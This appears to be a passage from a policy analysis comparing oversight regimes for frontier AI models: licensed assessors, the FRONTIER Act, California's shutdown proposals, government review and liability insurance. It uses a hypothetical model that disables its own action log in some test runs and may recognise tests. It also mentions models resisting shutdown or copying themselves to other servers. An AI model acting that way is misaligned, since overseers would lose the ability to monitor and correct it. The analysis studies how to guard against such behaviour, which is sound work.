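The bill gives IVOs a legal standard for passing a developer, which most AI assessors lack. The developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard could permit enormous risks. If a developer forecast $50 billion in benefits from a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion and the model might pass. Many people would object to that gamble, especially those who expected none of the benefits. The IVO would also have to judge forecasts about medicine or economic growth, although its expertise is in testing models. The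 Under Secretary would need to explain in regulations how to do this.

The licensing rules partly answer Scholl. An applicant must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified fail the legal standard, unless the IVO identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. The Under Secretary may also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which could expose a lenient IVO before anyone is harmed. However, the bill does not require these extra assessments, so their value would depend on the Under Secretary's budget and willingness to order them.

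The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill bars annual auditors from accepting fees that depend on the result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

A shortage of assessors would delay this part of the law. The duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. This is fair to developers, who could not otherwise comply, but strict licensing could postpone the whole system. The bill would let IVOs subcontract work to specialists, so a small group that tests for biological dangers could take part without being able to assess an entire company.

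Like the June discussion draft, the bill gives IVOs immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct. It limits that exception to death or serious injury and requires "clear and convincing evidence". Someone who lost a business but suffered no injury could recover nothing from the IVO, even if it had lied. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine of its own, so the main punishment is losing their licence.

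This immunity covers losses from an actual catastrophe, but it does not clearly stop a developer from suing an IVO over a false alarm that delayed a profitable release. An IVO could therefore face more legal risk from a mistaken warning than from a careless pass. The threat of losing its licence discourages careless passes, but Congress could remove the problem by protecting warnings that an IVO gives in good faith.

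The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning if there were no time to give any. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. No enacted state law contains anything similar.

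But the decision would rest with one political appointee. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who disliked regulation or was close to the developer might not act on an IVO's warning.

### Pre-emption and the bill's prospects

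As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside assessment or incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would become federal. California's registry of auditors might survive, because it places duties on auditors, not developers.

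Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep more protective laws. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Technology companies want a single national set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about a few rules for frontier developers. But a floor would remove one of the industry's main reasons to support the bill, because companies would have to obey both the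 federal rules and any stricter state ones.

OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026), Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is likely to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the bill. Bills that have not become law lapse when a new Congress begins, so the sponsors may have to introduce this one again.

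### California's November report

California's Government Operations Agency published its own plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November 2026. Hadfield was one of its four outside expert advisers. The plan resembles regulatory markets in some ways. The state would set the standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into tests. Unlike Fathom's plan, it would make assessment compulsory throughout a model's training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

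IVOs would give California their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which cites the Turkish agency Anadolu. Illinois officials, by contrast, will see only redacted audits. California could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and the report suggests that lawmakers consider having officials assign the assessors.

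The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, according to CalMatters, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. A percentage surcharge would add more to the price of a thorough assessment than to that of a quick one, so a flat charge on each developer would be better. Another recommendation is to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

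State officials could order a developer to shut down an AI model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had gone wrong.

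Under the proposal described in Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the developer would get the first chance to contain a problem, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused. Developers and their cloud providers would prepare plans for stopping training and disabling agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. These preparations may matter more than the legal power to order a shutdown, because an order is useless if nobody knows how to carry it out. Al Bayan also reports that a model already running on outside servers would still be difficult to stop.

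California would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they used to automate AI research. An IVO that visited once a year could miss most of this process, which strengthens the case for ongoing assessment.

None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but that promise does not include compulsory IVOs. Congress could also limit what California requires. The original FRONTIER Act would probably block California from making developers hire IVOs, though perhaps not from ordering shutdowns, which are not among the three subjects it reserves for federal law. Trahan's revised version would leave California much freer.

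### Testing by the government

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. He has said that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to the conservative newsletter amuse on X, which cites the Washington Examiner. His plan is known only in outline, and its effect would depend on whether the reviewing agency could block a release or only comment on it.

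Government review would stop developers from choosing their examiner. It would also stop them from paying the examiner, unless Congress funded the review with fees from the companies. The findings would go directly to people who might have the power to act on them. But a president could press an agency to approve a favoured company's model or delay a rival's.

The newsletter warns mainly about delay. It argues that a shortage of assessors has the same effect as a ban if each appointment takes nine months. A company with billions in revenue can wait, but a laboratory with 12 engineers may run out of money. The newsletter applies the same argument to licensed private assessors. Delay would matter less under the FRONTIER Act, because only very large developers would need an IVO.

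Its suggested remedies would work for both public and private assessors. Congress could require assessors to publish their waiting times and give written reasons for a refusal, and could let developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. Transferring evidence would save a developer from repeating a year of work when it changed assessors, but it would also make shopping around easier, so the new assessor should receive the unfavourable evidence too.

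A government could instead run only the most sensitive tests itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who carries out audits in nine risky fields, including aviation, telecommunications and medical software. It found that public bodies were more involved where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to check. In aviation, public bodies help to design the tests, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee those firms.

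Applying this pattern to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need full or partial access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit a company's governance and security, and run tests that require only prompting the model and reading its answers, under a public body's supervision. Public money and industry fees would pay for the system. They roughly estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees.

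Their division of labour is sensible because it uses scarce government experts where a private assessor's mistake or leak would do the most damage. The evidence for it is limited because, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge, they recorded who does the auditing in each field but not whether it works. Even in aviation, American regulators had left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Public testers make mistakes too, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its July hacking exercise.

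### Compulsory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes replacing hired assessors with compulsory liability insurance. AI Frontiers argues that an insurer, unlike an IVO paid by a developer, would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk and something went wrong.

The insurer could test a model itself or hire an assessor. Either way, the tester would work for someone who wanted an accurate result. If the model did poorly, the insurer could charge a higher premium, demand better safeguards or refuse to insure it. If the law required insurance before release, developers could not release a model that no insurer would cover.

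But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to cover. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. A new safeguard would halve the risk and cost $2 million a year. It would save society $5 million a year on average, so it would be well worth buying. If the policy paid out at most $1 billion, however, the insurer would save only $500,000 a year and would have no financial reason to insist on the safeguard. The developer would have a reason to care about the other $9 billion only if it could afford to pay.

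A higher limit would help until the possible losses exceeded what insurers could cover. American law handles a similar problem in nuclear power by making operators buy private insurance, making all of them contribute after a very serious accident at any one plant, and capping the total they owe. A shared fund like this would give AI developers a reason to worry about their competitors' safety too, although victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above the cap.

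Liability law matters as much as the limit. An insurer pays what the developer owes, so it has little at stake if courts decide that a developer is not responsible when a criminal misuses its model. A legislature that relied on insurance would first have to settle whether developers are liable for such misuse. It would also have to stop insurers from excluding the worst disasters, since excluding them is the obvious way to offer a cheap policy.

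Insurers usually set prices by studying past claims, but AI has caused no catastrophe for them to study. A new insurer might therefore set its premiums too low, collect them for years and go bankrupt after the first large claim. Scholl identifies the same timing problem among credit rating agencies. Requiring insurers to hold enough money in reserve would reduce this problem. Insurance should work better for frequent, moderate losses, such as damage from badly isolated tests, than for a disaster that might happen once in a century.

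### Comparing the proposals

The table shows the main differences. Some entries depend on details that the proposals leave open.

| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government sets outcomes; private regulators set detailed rules | Licensed private regulator | Developer | Private regulator, if the law gives it that power | Private regulator, which can lose its licence |
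| Fathom's plan | Government sets outcomes | IVO, if the developer opts in | Developer | Nobody; the IVO can only refuse a certificate | IVO, which can lose its licence; developer in court, with partial protection |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department | Licensed IVO that the developer chooses | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | IVO through its licence, and in court only for wilful misconduct |
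| California's report | State | Licensed IVO, which the state might assign | Developer | State officials, in an emergency | IVO, which can lose its licence |
| Mandatory government review | Government | Government agency | Not specified | Agency, if the law lets it refuse | Agency, to the legislature and the courts |
| Public bodies for sensitive tests | Public body, with help from private auditors | Public body for sensitive tests; private firms for others | Taxpayers and industry | Regulator, if the law gives it that power | Public body for its own tests and its supervision of others |
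| Compulsory insurance | Legislature sets the required cover; insurer sets conditions | Insurer or an assessor it hires | Developer, through premiums | Insurers, if release without cover is illegal | Insurer, which pays up to the policy's limit |

### A serious flaw one week before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model next Monday. Today its assessor finds that in 6 of 200 test runs the model switched off the log of its actions. The assessor calls this a serious flaw. The developer replies that the test environment was badly built and that customers will never see the behaviour, and either could be right.

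In a regulatory market, the private regulator could order a delay if the law allowed it. The developer would have to obey but could switch regulators the next year, and the regulator would know that. A government could weaken this threat by requiring a developer to explain any switch and hand over the previous regulator's file.

Under Fathom's plan, the IVO could refuse to certify the model, but the developer could still release it on Monday if it thought being first to market was worth a greater risk of losing a lawsuit.

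The FRONTIER Act would get the warning to the government but might not resolve the dispute before the release. The IVO would have up to seven days to send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer. The developer would have another seven days to answer, and the IVO would then have seven more to say whether the answer was adequate. Even if the IVO reported the flaw today, it might not give its opinion until a week after the release.

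The bill would penalize the developer for withholding access or failing to respond, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary might issue a regulation requiring the developer to follow that advice. The attorney general could also go to court if the developer's own framework promised not to release a model that disabled its logs.

If the IVO decided that the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the release. But a model that disables its log in 3% of tests may be seriously flawed without posing an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case the emergency power would not apply.

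California's plan has a similar but smaller gap. The state would get the full finding, and releasing the model would be unlawful if the state had set a standard for reliable logs. Officials could also argue that a model able to hide its actions created a serious risk of losing control, which could justify a shutdown order even if no disaster was imminent. Without such a standard or risk, the developer could release the model.

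A government agency with the power to approve releases could make the developer wait. This would protect the public best if the flaw were real, but a false alarm could delay a harmless model for months. The agency should have to give written reasons and a date for its decision.

Stein and colleagues would have a public body examine the model's inner workings, which might show whether it had recognised the test as artificial. They also advise developers to decide before a test how they will respond to each result. If this developer had promised to delay any model that disabled its logs in more than 1% of runs, the two sides would only have to argue about whether the test was sound.

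An insurer could refuse to cover the model until the developer had fixed the log, or charge more for the risk. The developer could look for another insurer before Monday, but that insurer would have its own money at stake too. This works only if the insurer learns about the flaw in time. The law would have to require the developer to disclose the flaw to every insurer it approached, and to get approval for each new model rather than rely on an annual policy.

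Most of these proposals lack a rule for what happens while the two sides disagree. A legislature could add a short automatic pause, perhaps 14 days, during which a second assessor not chosen by the developer would repeat the disputed test. If the pause cost the developer $100 million and releasing a flawed model would cause $1 billion in harm on average, the pause would be worthwhile whenever the first assessor had more than a 10% chance of being right, provided the second test settled the question. If the second assessor confirmed the flaw, the developer would have to fix it before release. The fixed limit would keep one mistaken assessor from blocking a safe model indefinitely.
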